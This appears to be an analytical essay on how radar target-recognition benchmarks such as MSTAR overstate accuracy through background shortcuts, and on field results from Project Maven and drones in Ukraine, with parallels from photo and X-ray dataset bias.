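A larger problem is that researchers may choose methods that suit a peculiarity of the test. SAMPLE's makers, for example, shifted each real image until the vehicle lined up exactly with its simulated counterpart. Doing this in the field would require knowing which vehicle was in the image.

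In 2022, Camus and colleagues checked how much this mattered. They undid the alignment and added other individual T-72s and BMP-2s to the test. In a harder test, they trained the same kind of network on images simulated from the internet models and tested it on the standard MSTAR images, which cover all headings. They repeated both tests after training with images randomly shifted by up to five pixels.

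| Technique | Original SAMPLE | Altered SAMPLE | Altered SAMPLE, with shifts | MSTAR | MSTAR, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 47.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 46.9% | 56.3% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Noise, dropout and adversarial training | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 21.9% | 36.9% |

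The network that won on the original SAMPLE test scored 91.1% there and 47.9% on the altered test. The added vehicles cannot explain the whole drop, since about three quarters of the images still showed vehicles that matched the simulation. Even if the network had misidentified every added vehicle, it should have scored about 68%. At least 20 points of the loss therefore came from undoing the alignment.

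SAMPLE scores are a worse guide to the results in the last column. Noise and dropout, which had added 24 points on SAMPLE, lowered accuracy by 13 points here. Adversarial training alone was the best method, though it ranked eighth of the ten combinations on SAMPLE.

Camus and colleagues then combined adversarial training with random changes to the simulated radar and its surroundings, including the resolution and the brightness of the clutter. With a larger network and some averaging, accuracy on MSTAR reached 75%. Randomizing the clutter also meant they didn't have to use the test images to choose a single brightness level. With a fixed level, a simpler network scored 25.5% at the worst level they tried and 43.1% at the best level, which was close to the average clutter brightness in MSTAR.

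Better simulation brought further gains. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) used the same vehicle models in two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. MOCEM, the older one, finds strongly reflecting shapes, such as plates and corners, and calculates their echoes with formulas. Training on MOCEM images gave 80.6% accuracy on MSTAR, compared with 86.4% for Salsa images and 87.9% for both together. The combined system identified 76% of the T-72s correctly and misclassified another 20% as T-62s. The 2026 system, with its mixture of grounds, reached 87%.

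These scores are lower than the best on SAMPLE, but they are better evidence of how well a network would recognize an enemy's vehicles, because the vehicle models were not copies of the test vehicles. The networks also never trained on MSTAR's ground, so they could not have learned which patch of grass went with which vehicle. That is an advantage because Shaya's network identified 73.3% of the vehicles in these test images from the ground alone.

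The 99% accuracy usually reported for networks trained on real images is also a poor standard for judging the remaining gap, because those networks are tested on the same individual vehicles they were trained on. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained a network on real images with only one T-72 and tested it on the others. Accuracy fell from 93% to 72%, below the 77% they had achieved with simulated images. For the BMP-2, it fell from 80% to 68%, compared with 80% with simulated images. The comparison somewhat favors simulation, because the system trained on simulated images used a different network and averaged the answers of ten copies.

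All these systems were tested on images from the MSTAR collections, and the French team had worked with the same standard test set for years. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) added more vehicle variants and some vehicles outside the library to SAMPLE, which allows harder tests but not tests on a new radar or site. In 2025, Camus and colleagues reported "similar results" on real images of other vehicles, taken with a different radar and never seen by the team that trained the networks. This is the right kind of test for the problem of selection, but they published no accuracy figures for it.

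## Results outside the test range: an Air Force trial, Project Maven and drones in Ukraine

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental target recognition program in which the sensor and the viewing angle changed at the same time. One sensor first supplied slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile, and a second then supplied views of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it was 90% confident.

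The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and any of the three could have caused the failure, although the Defense One article on his remarks, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, calls the change a "subtle tweak". In the ATRNet-STAR radar images, a 45-degree change of angle cut average accuracy to 26%. As for the number of missiles, a program that had learned to report one per picture would find a quarter of them in pictures that each showed four.

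Simpson did not say which change mattered most, and the Air Force did not publish the trial's design or the number of images. If there were only 20 images and the program got five right, its true accuracy could be from about 10% to 50%. A recognizer that relies on the object itself can also fail when only the angle changes, so the trial isn't evidence of a shortcut.

Simpson described a test of experimental software, but later accounts have made the trial sound like a combat result. Air Force Times wrote in March 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions".

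### What 90% confidence should mean

Simpson was less worried by the low accuracy than by the program's confidence. A recognizer is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given at 90% confidence are correct. A common measure, similar to the error E in AdaptSAPS, sorts the answers into groups by confidence and adds up the gaps:

Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

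where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. If every answer in Simpson's trial had a confidence of 90%, there would be one group, and the error would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. If 90% was only the average confidence, the error would be at least that large.

Such an error does most harm when someone combines the program's answer with other evidence. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a missile, while an accuracy of 25% means odds of 3 to 1 against, so the program overstated the odds by a factor of 27. Suppose an analyst also has an independent report that lowers the odds of a missile by a factor of nine. If the analyst trusts the program's confidence, the chance of a missile will seem to be 50%, but based on the program's actual accuracy it is less than 4%.

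Calibration is separate from accuracy, because even a poor recognizer is well calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy. Engineers can often correct overconfidence by comparing the program's confidence scores with its results on labeled images and rescaling the scores, but the correction holds only for similar images. The missile program could have been perfectly calibrated on oblique views and still have reported 90% confidence on overhead views, for much the same reason that a forced-choice classifier can label a vehicle with high confidence when that type of vehicle was missing from its training data.

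Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That is a fair explanation for the 25% accuracy, but less so for the 90% confidence. An air force will never have images of every missile from every angle, so it needs software whose confidence falls when the view is unfamiliar.

### Project Maven's first deployments

The longest public record of recognition in the field comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Allen (2017) reports that people labeled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets. The software began processing video from small ScanEagle drones in December 2017.

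A few days into the trial, Project Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Just over a week after the start, following six rounds of refinement, it was correct about 80% of the time. The developers had trained it on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location differed in having, for instance, more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals.

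Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, explained the retraining at a conference in Washington in May 2018, C4ISRNET reported. If the software marked a palm tree as a person, the analyst could press a button labeled "train AI". The button saved the video frames before and after the mistake, and people then relabeled those frames for the developers. A new version could be in the field in about a day.

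The Maven team did not publish how it measured the 80%. If the team tested the software on video from the site where it had just retrained it, the figure resembles a standard MSTAR score, because the training and test data would share the same ground and perhaps the same parked trucks. The figure would then be a fair estimate of the software's performance at that site the following week, but not at a new site.

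Accounts of what users thought of the software are hard to reconcile. Allen wrote that month that it was getting "strong praise" from intelligence analysts. The journalist Katrina Manson interviewed many of the people involved for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, relates that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

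The two accounts may describe the same deployment. Government Executive placed the first deployment in the Middle East and Floyd placed it in Africa, but both mention six rounds of retraining. An accuracy of 80% and a finding that most detections were wrong can both be correct if they measure different things.

Manson gave one reason in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The early software judged every video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off. Suppose a truck is in view for one second, or 30 frames, and the software marks it in 18 of them. Ten bushes are also in view, and the software mistakes each for a vehicle in three frames. The software has found the only truck in the scene and marked it in 60% of the frames, but 30 of its 48 detections, or 62.5%, are wrong. A report could use any of these results to describe the software's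 accuracy.

The results also depend on a confidence threshold that users set. Floyd said some operators might ask to see only objects about which the software was at least 80% confident, while others might go down to 20% to catch things a person would miss. As with Lincoln Laboratory's detector, an accuracy figure means little unless the threshold is also given. Objects scored at 80% will be correctly identified about 80% of the time only if the software is well calibrated at that location.

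### From desert to jungle and snow

Maven's software improved in the deserts where it was first used but performed poorly elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022, the software could not recognize tanks or objects in snow. It also could not detect when a tank had lost its turret, so it did not help assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

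The figures show that performance fell sharply with real users and real targets, but not how much of the loss came from the change of background. Nobody has published a control that would show this, such as a test of the same vehicles against both backgrounds. Software that had learned to find people by their contrast with sand would be expected to do worse in the Philippines, as this software did, but Manson says that the objects there were different too. A Russian tank in snow also differs from an Afghan pickup truck in more than its background.

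The remedy in Ukraine was again retraining. The Maven team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain their software. Manson says the scores "started to come back up" but gives no final figure. *Point, click, destroy* adds that the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. Picking the best of so many is sensible, but it means the chosen algorithms will do a little worse in use than they did on the images used to select them.

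The same review reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after its deployment in Ukraine. Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 radar system produced 0.3 per square kilometer, though on only 5 square kilometers and with a different sensor. At Maven's rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 false detections. If that area held 50 real vehicles and the software found 30 of them, only about 3% of its detections would be real.

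### Sixty percent against 84

The most quoted figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. According to those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that did most to develop Maven for targeting.

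Little is public about how these figures were measured. The reports omit the number of images, whether the analysts and the software saw the same ones, and how long the analysts had. They also don't specify whether the 60% is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its detections that were right. Bad weather would presumably have made the analysts worse too, but there is no analyst figure to compare with the 30%.

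It is also unclear who decided the correct answers. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The first labelers were military volunteers, whose work Manson calls inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Floyd, however, had called the airmen who labeled images while waiting for security clearances "tremendous". If people as accurate as the analysts in the 2024 comparison had labeled the test images, a flawless recognizer would have scored only 84%.

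No official figure since then is comparable. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy", which is easier than naming the object's type.

### Drones in Ukraine

Attack drones can use two kinds of software that are easily confused. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight, when jamming may cut the radio link. The software only has to follow a patch of the image from frame to frame, without recognizing it as a tank. With automatic recognition, the software finds and identifies the target itself.

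The impressive numbers from Ukraine are mostly about guidance. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to around 70% or 80%. These figures are estimates, not the results of a controlled comparison, and because they measure hits, they provide almost no evidence of how well software can pick out a target.

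Ukrainian makers are more modest about recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in an article Air Force Times carried in March 2026, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because they are camouflaged. He did not say how many targets or which drones he based this on, so it is his judgment rather than a measured rate. But he sells semi-autonomous drones, so he had no obvious reason to understate what they can do. He thought autonomous targeting worked well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times said they leave the decision to strike to a human operator.

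In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US is developing for a war in the Pacific. Developers retrained Maven's algorithms on many images of Chinese ships, and the algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. But spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Manson puts much of the blame on late deliveries, infighting, and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different drones.

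Unlike snow or jungle, camouflage is a deliberate attempt to defeat the software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a person detector that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested with US Marines. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines walking around. Then eight Marines tried to reach it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. This is an anecdote about a single day, and it doesn't include how often the detector worked on people walking normally. But the Marines needed no technical knowledge to find views missing from the training data, and an enemy would have more than a day to look for them.

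### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to the UN and Iranian officials. The US was using Maven in the campaign, and many people took the strike as proof that AI cannot recognize targets.

The press reports so far do not support that. The school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. According to Air Force Times, sources told CNN that US Central Command used coordinates based on intelligence that did not reflect the change. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a preliminary military assessment consistent with this account, and officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the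 Headlines* also attributes the strike to faulty historical data.

If these accounts are right, the missile hit the building it was aimed at, and the mistake was about who was inside. Even a perfect image recognizer would have reported a building. The strike therefore isn't evidence about image recognition, though it may be evidence about the speed of AI-assisted targeting and the time left for checking.

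### Why field accuracy is hard to know

In a war, nobody can measure what share of the tanks the software missed, because nobody knows where every tank is, as someone does on a test range. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, the software finds 40 of them, and analysts looking at the same images find 10 more. The software appears to have found 40 of 50, or 80%, when it really found 40%.

Statisticians have a partial remedy, which wildlife biologists use to count animals. If two searches are independent, the total can be estimated as

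N = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

If the software finds 40 tanks, analysts who haven't seen its results find 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. But the searches are rarely independent, because the software and the analysts both tend to find tanks in the open and miss the ones under nets. The lists overlap too much, so the estimate is too low and the software seems to find a larger share of the tanks than it does.

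Strikes do not reliably show whether targets were identified correctly either, because a drone may destroy the evidence and few people can safely go and look. In Somalia, however, the outside monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Minimum civilian deaths per alleged strike therefore rose from about 0.4 to 0.5.

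That does not measure Maven's accuracy. The US had also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly beforehand, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The operators in Somalia had at first unplugged the software. The Intercept's article *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) makes the more defensible claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

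Human review also hides the software's errors. Kraus reports that in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed on as many as 267 possible targets in a day with Maven's help. Analysts had already reviewed these, so even a complete record of what happened to them would describe the analysts and the software together. Errors collected through the "train AI" button will include too few misses, because analysts press it when they notice a mistake, and a mark on a palm tree is much easier to notice than a missing mark on a hidden truck.

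Some people know more than the public, but Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is secret. Secrecy about weaknesses is reasonable in wartime, since an enemy who knew that the software failed in snow would move when it snowed. But it leaves outsiders with a few remarks by interested parties and no test data, much like the people who argued about Philco-Ford's tank detector.

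### Who tests the software

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires realistic operational tests and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's special reviews apply to weapons that select and attack targets on their own, whereas Maven leaves the final decision to a person. In December 2024 the Pentagon added DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

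The ability to carry out such tests is more doubtful. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, a 2023 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge of the problem. The Air Force had run the MSTAR evaluations a quarter of a century earlier, but it lacked a way to apply that kind of testing routinely to software that developers retrain every few days.

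In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing across the armed forces by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said it was removing duplicated work, and the individual services still run their own tests. But the office is valuable partly because it is independent of the people who want a system to succeed.

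In February 2026 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection center by about 90% and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. These cuts affect what anyone can learn from strikes, because these staff are among the few people whose job is to find out what a missile hit.

NGA, by contrast, started a pilot program in 2024 to accredit computer-vision models, aiming to set a government standard for their robustness and reliability, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). The agency has since written formal criteria and a standard "model card" for describing models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported two accredited models, one of them from NGA's own Maven program.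 More recently, the agency has invited companies to submit models to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

Common criteria are an improvement on each supplier reporting its own scores, but two problems could limit the accreditation's value. NGA both runs Maven and accredits it, so the accreditation may not be independent. Retraining also changes what was accredited. A model that developers update overnight for a new region is no longer quite the model that passed, and a 90-day process is too slow to accredit daily updates.

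### The case for imperfect recognizers

Maven's defenders argue that its software can search far more imagery than people could, and that people then check what it finds. This argument does not require the software to be as accurate as an analyst. During a live raid in Somalia, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. Without a count of failures, these two successes do not establish a success rate, but they show that software and people can miss different things.

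How much this helps depends on how the software and the analysts work together. Suppose that the 2024 figures are shares of tanks found, and that the two make independent errors.

| Way of working | Share of tanks found |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 60% |
| Analysts alone | 84% |
| Analysts search everything and also check the software's finds | up to 94% |
| Analysts look only at what the software marks | 50% |

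The third figure is 1 − 0.40 × 0.16, which generously assumes that the analysts confirm every tank the software finds. The last is 0.60 × 0.84. The same mediocre recognizer improves the analysts' results in the first of these cases and makes them much worse in the second. Defenders would reply that the last row is still an improvement when nobody would otherwise have looked at the images, as is the case for most drone video.

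Labor savings are the best-known part of the case. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 a team of 20 using Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two wars differed in many other ways, and much of the gain came from putting scattered data on one screen, not from recognizing objects. An NGA official said in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had since raised it to 5,000.

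That speed makes it harder for people to check each target. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds, though each reviewer may have much longer if enough people work at once. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" Someone working like that adds little protection when the program gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

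The defenders also argue that recognizers improve quickly once they have local data. Col. Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until 2021, maintained that using AI in war before it was reliable was the only way to make it reliable. The record partly supports this. Accuracy rose within days in 2017, and rose again in Ukraine after initially collapsing. Developers also can't collect images of every place where a war might start. For a system that watches one region for months, with analysts who correct it, retraining may be more worthwhile than searching for software that works everywhere.

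But retraining helps only after the software has failed in the new place and someone has noticed. In Ukraine the Americans had time to retrain it because they were not fighting themselves, and a long column of Russian tanks on a road gave them plenty of images. Manson points out that an army may have neither in the first days of a war, when speed matters most. Retraining also has to start again when the snow melts or the enemy changes its camouflage.

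## Why MSTAR stayed the standard, and when other fields found the same problem

Maven's users found out within days when its software did badly in a new place, but researchers who used MSTAR got no such feedback. MSTAR stayed their main benchmark long after 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach warned that a classifier could score well on it using only the grass in the images.

By then the images were already popular. The Air Force Research Laboratory's bibliography, *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), has 150 entries compiled in October 2003. Eleven are duplicates, which leaves about 139 papers, the earliest from 1997. Only ten titles mention moved parts, vehicle variants, hidden vehicles or extended operating conditions, and eight of those are by Bir Bhanu and his coauthors. No title mentions the ground as a clue to the vehicle's identity.

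Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf reported that citations of MSTAR were still growing in 2020. More recently, Liu and colleagues put the share of radar ATR studies that use MSTAR at more than half.

### The cost of a replacement

A warning about a benchmark changes little if researchers have nothing else to use. Schumacher and Rosenbach had a more realistic collection, the QinetiQ images, but Liu and colleagues do not list it as openly available. Later alternatives had drawbacks. Gotcha, a 2012 release with 13 types of civilian vehicle, consists of raw radar echoes, which are less convenient than finished images. A 2019 collection contains laboratory images of two scale models.

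ATRNet-STAR gives an idea of how much work a full replacement takes. The project lasted from April 2023 to October 2024, and the university hired a company in Beijing to collect and label the images. The targets were ordinary cars, buses and trucks. A team that wanted to image foreign tanks would also have to obtain them and get permission to publish the images. Yu (2022) writes in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective* that getting suitable data is a major challenge in ATR and often impossible. Even the public MSTAR release leaves out some of the targets that the program imaged.

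Public radar datasets are easier to build for ships than for tanks. Satellites already image harbors, and researchers can label the ships from global tracking records, although some of the labels are wrong. Two public radar collections of ships appeared in 2018 and 2020, the first with 26,679 images. Tanks, unlike ships, do not broadcast their identity, and most satellite radar is too coarse to tell one vehicle from another.

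Photographs cost less to collect than radar images, and researchers who worked with them replaced their benchmarks much faster. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) describes a series of data sets, each meant to correct the faults of earlier ones. Critics wanted to retire Caltech-101, a popular set of pictures of 101 kinds of object, as early as 2006, and within a few years researchers had several larger collections from the internet. These researchers also competed for record scores, so competition alone cannot explain why MSTAR lasted. The cost and secrecy of radar data probably mattered more.

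Replacing a data set does not necessarily fix its problems. Torralba and Efros thought that new data sets kept turning out to have "much the same biases", and this later happened with ATRNet-STAR.

### Free access and doubtful comparisons

Anyone could use the MSTAR images, including students with no military connections. AFRL lists a thesis from the University of Texas at San Antonio and a 2001 paper in the journal of China's National University of Defense Technology, where Liu and colleagues later built ATRNet-STAR.

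MSTAR also had advantages over later collections. Liu and colleagues point out that it includes the phase of each echo (its position in the wave cycle) as well as its strength, while many other data sets have only the strength. It has similar numbers of images for each vehicle, whereas the ship collections have many images of a few types and very few of the rest. Researchers can also look up the vehicles online.

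Every new paper made MSTAR more attractive, because it gave the next researcher another result to compare against. But many of these comparisons were unsound because the papers used different versions of the tests. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 versions of the extended ones. Liu and colleagues also put the total at more than 50.

Even "the ten-type test" can mean different things. One common version uses three individual BMP-2s and three T-72s, which gives 3,203 test images. Another uses one of each, which gives 2,425 images but doesn't test whether the classifier can recognize a second T-72. Crop sizes also differ. A full 128-pixel-wide chip has four times as many pixels as one cropped to 64, and nearly all the extra pixels show ground.

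Researchers made the tests harder, but often only in software, by adding noise, blanking out 10% to 50% of the target, or coarsening the resolution from 0.3 to 0.7 meters. These changes take almost no effort and leave every vehicle on its original ground. Blanking out part of a target also imitates real obstacles poorly, as Liu and colleagues show with images of vehicles partly hidden in their own scenes.

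The usual test at steeper angles has real images but only three vehicles: the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23/4. Li and colleagues found that, at 17 degrees, the ground around the BRDM-2 was more than twice as bright as the ground around the ZSU-23/4. If that difference persists at 30 degrees, it could help a classifier on this test too.

### Rewards for a higher score

There is less direct evidence that academic rewards kept MSTAR in use, since nobody seems to have studied why journals accepted or rejected ATR papers. But researchers who removed the brightness clue risked reporting lower scores, since all eight of Li and colleagues' networks did worse on the standard test without it.

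Researchers could still report only tiny gains. On 2,425 images, a system with 99.0% accuracy makes about 24 errors and one with 99.3% makes about 17. If the images were independent, chance would give the first score a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that the second system is better, even at recognizing these particular vehicles.

Researchers who work with photographs had the same trouble. Torralba and Efros cite a statistical test that found no significant difference among the top eight entries in a 2010 competition. They describe "creeping overfitting", in which a whole field gradually adapts its methods to one data set, and suggest treating benchmarks as a basic check on a new method instead of a contest.

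### Tests that outsiders could not see

Government evaluators were best placed to correct the public scores because they had other data. In November 2000 a Pentagon office asked the ATR Working Group, a body of government, industry and university specialists, to write guidelines for official test packages. Merle, Reynolds and colleagues (2002) describe the guidelines in *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments*. Each package would have widely distributed images for development and self-testing, and a sequestered part that the government could use to judge whether a system was ready for use.

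This was a sound way to protect a test, but it left university researchers and journal reviewers with only the published scores. Sponsors could rely on the sequestered results, so they had little reason to care whether a published 99% meant anything. If a famous method had failed a secret test, that failure would have done more to discredit the published scores than another warning, but outsiders would not have heard about it. This explanation is plausible, though no participant has confirmed it.

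Yu describes a similar divide in China. Many researchers who develop recognition techniques struggle to learn about or take part in the design of whole systems, and manufacturers rarely update the recognition software after delivery. In 2022, Yu still considered ATR testing immature.

### The case for MSTAR

Before MSTAR, developers reported results on small collections that few others could check. MSTAR's builders arguably supplied better tests than most researchers chose to run, including standard experiments, images collected under extended conditions and, later, AdaptSAPS.

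Public release also made it possible to discover the fault. Schumacher and Rosenbach, Li and colleagues, and Shaya could all remove the vehicles from the images and publish the results. If the Air Force had kept the whole collection secret, the ground in the images would have been just as informative about the vehicle's class, but only a few insiders could have found out.

The MSTAR images are still well suited to controlled studies. Researchers know which individual vehicle each chip shows, the vehicle's heading and the radar's angle, and they have vehicle outlines and matching simulations. The plain grass makes it easier to change one thing, such as the brightness of the ground, because it has none of the walls that complicate ATRNet-STAR's city scenes.

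None of this justifies using MSTAR to rank recognizers. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the link between background and target class and the well-known test images among its serious faults, then compare dozens of algorithms by their MSTAR scores because MSTAR is the field's standard. That was a practical choice for a survey in 2020, since no other data set had enough results to compare, but it also gave later researchers another reason to use MSTAR.

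### How other fields measured the problem

The car classifier that Gwern cites was one of six that Torralba and Efros trained, each on a different collection of photographs. Their average score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Another classifier correctly identified which of twelve collections a picture came from 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Accuracy was 61% on pictures from five collections cropped to show only a car, against 20% for guessing.

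But the cars themselves differed between collections. One collection had many racing cars and another had mostly side views, so the drop from 53.4% to 27.5% does not measure reliance on backgrounds. The study also found a version of ATR's confuser problem. For three of the six collections, adding car-free pictures from the other five to the test lowered the car-detection score by 16% to 20%.

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues mention is a clearer case of a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its area under the ROC curve was 0.931 on other patients from those systems and 0.815 on patients from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1%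 of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an area of 0.861. A network could easily use the hospital system as a clue, since another network trained to identify it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the clue. They built five training sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, but divided the pneumonia cases differently between the two hospital systems.

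| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Score on the same two systems | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network trained on balanced data scored worst on held-out X-rays from the same source as its training data, but best at the new hospital, in Indiana. Someone choosing among the five networks by the usual held-out test would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but they drop when the training data is unbalanced in either direction, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

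Among studies of ordinary photographs, *Noise or Signal*, by Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), is the most similar to the radar experiments. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. The networks were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

They also found a good way to measure how much an ordinary network uses the background. They cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture, which came from the same class in one version of the test and from a random class in the other. Pasting leaves the same unnatural edges in both versions, so the edges cannot explain a difference between them. Accuracy was 6 to 22 points lower with random backgrounds, depending on the network. Belloni and colleagues' radar test a year later, which blacked out parts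 of each chip, had no such control.

More accurate networks tended to use more information from the backgrounds but also performed better when the backgrounds changed. This is another reason to interpret SARATR-X's high background-only scores cautiously.

Also in 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google examined networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data, but their scores varied more under changed conditions, such as on eye scans from a type of camera absent from training. The researchers called the problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many possible rules a network learns.

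WILDS, published in 2021, turned such changes into a standard set of tests. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes it as covering shifts in time, geography and data source. Chakraborty objects that such benchmarks often stay within one family of data, so they may not show how a system will do on images that someone else collected in another way. MSTAR's extended conditions have the same limitation, because they all come from one program and one radar.

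The gap remains in much larger collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated Torralba and Efros's comparison using collections of the size that developers use to train large models. Because the collections share no labels, the networks were trained to match altered copies of the same picture. On new pictures from the CC collection, a network trained on CC had a loss of 1.76, where lower is better, and one trained on the YFCC collection had a loss of 2.20. For every collection, the best training data came from the collection itself. This result measures how well general features carry over between collections, which is related to shortcut learning but does not prove it.

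Researchers still use controls that isolate the object. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places each cut-out object on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. If a network failed only on black, the black pixels would be a more likely cause than the missing scenery.

### Influence or parallel discovery

The table compares early examples of several ideas in the two literatures. There may be older ones on either side.

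| Idea | Target recognition | Photographs and X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping test images from developers | 2002, Merle and colleagues | 2008, the PASCAL competition |
| Changing test conditions in a stated way | 1998, MSTAR's extended conditions | 2021, WILDS |
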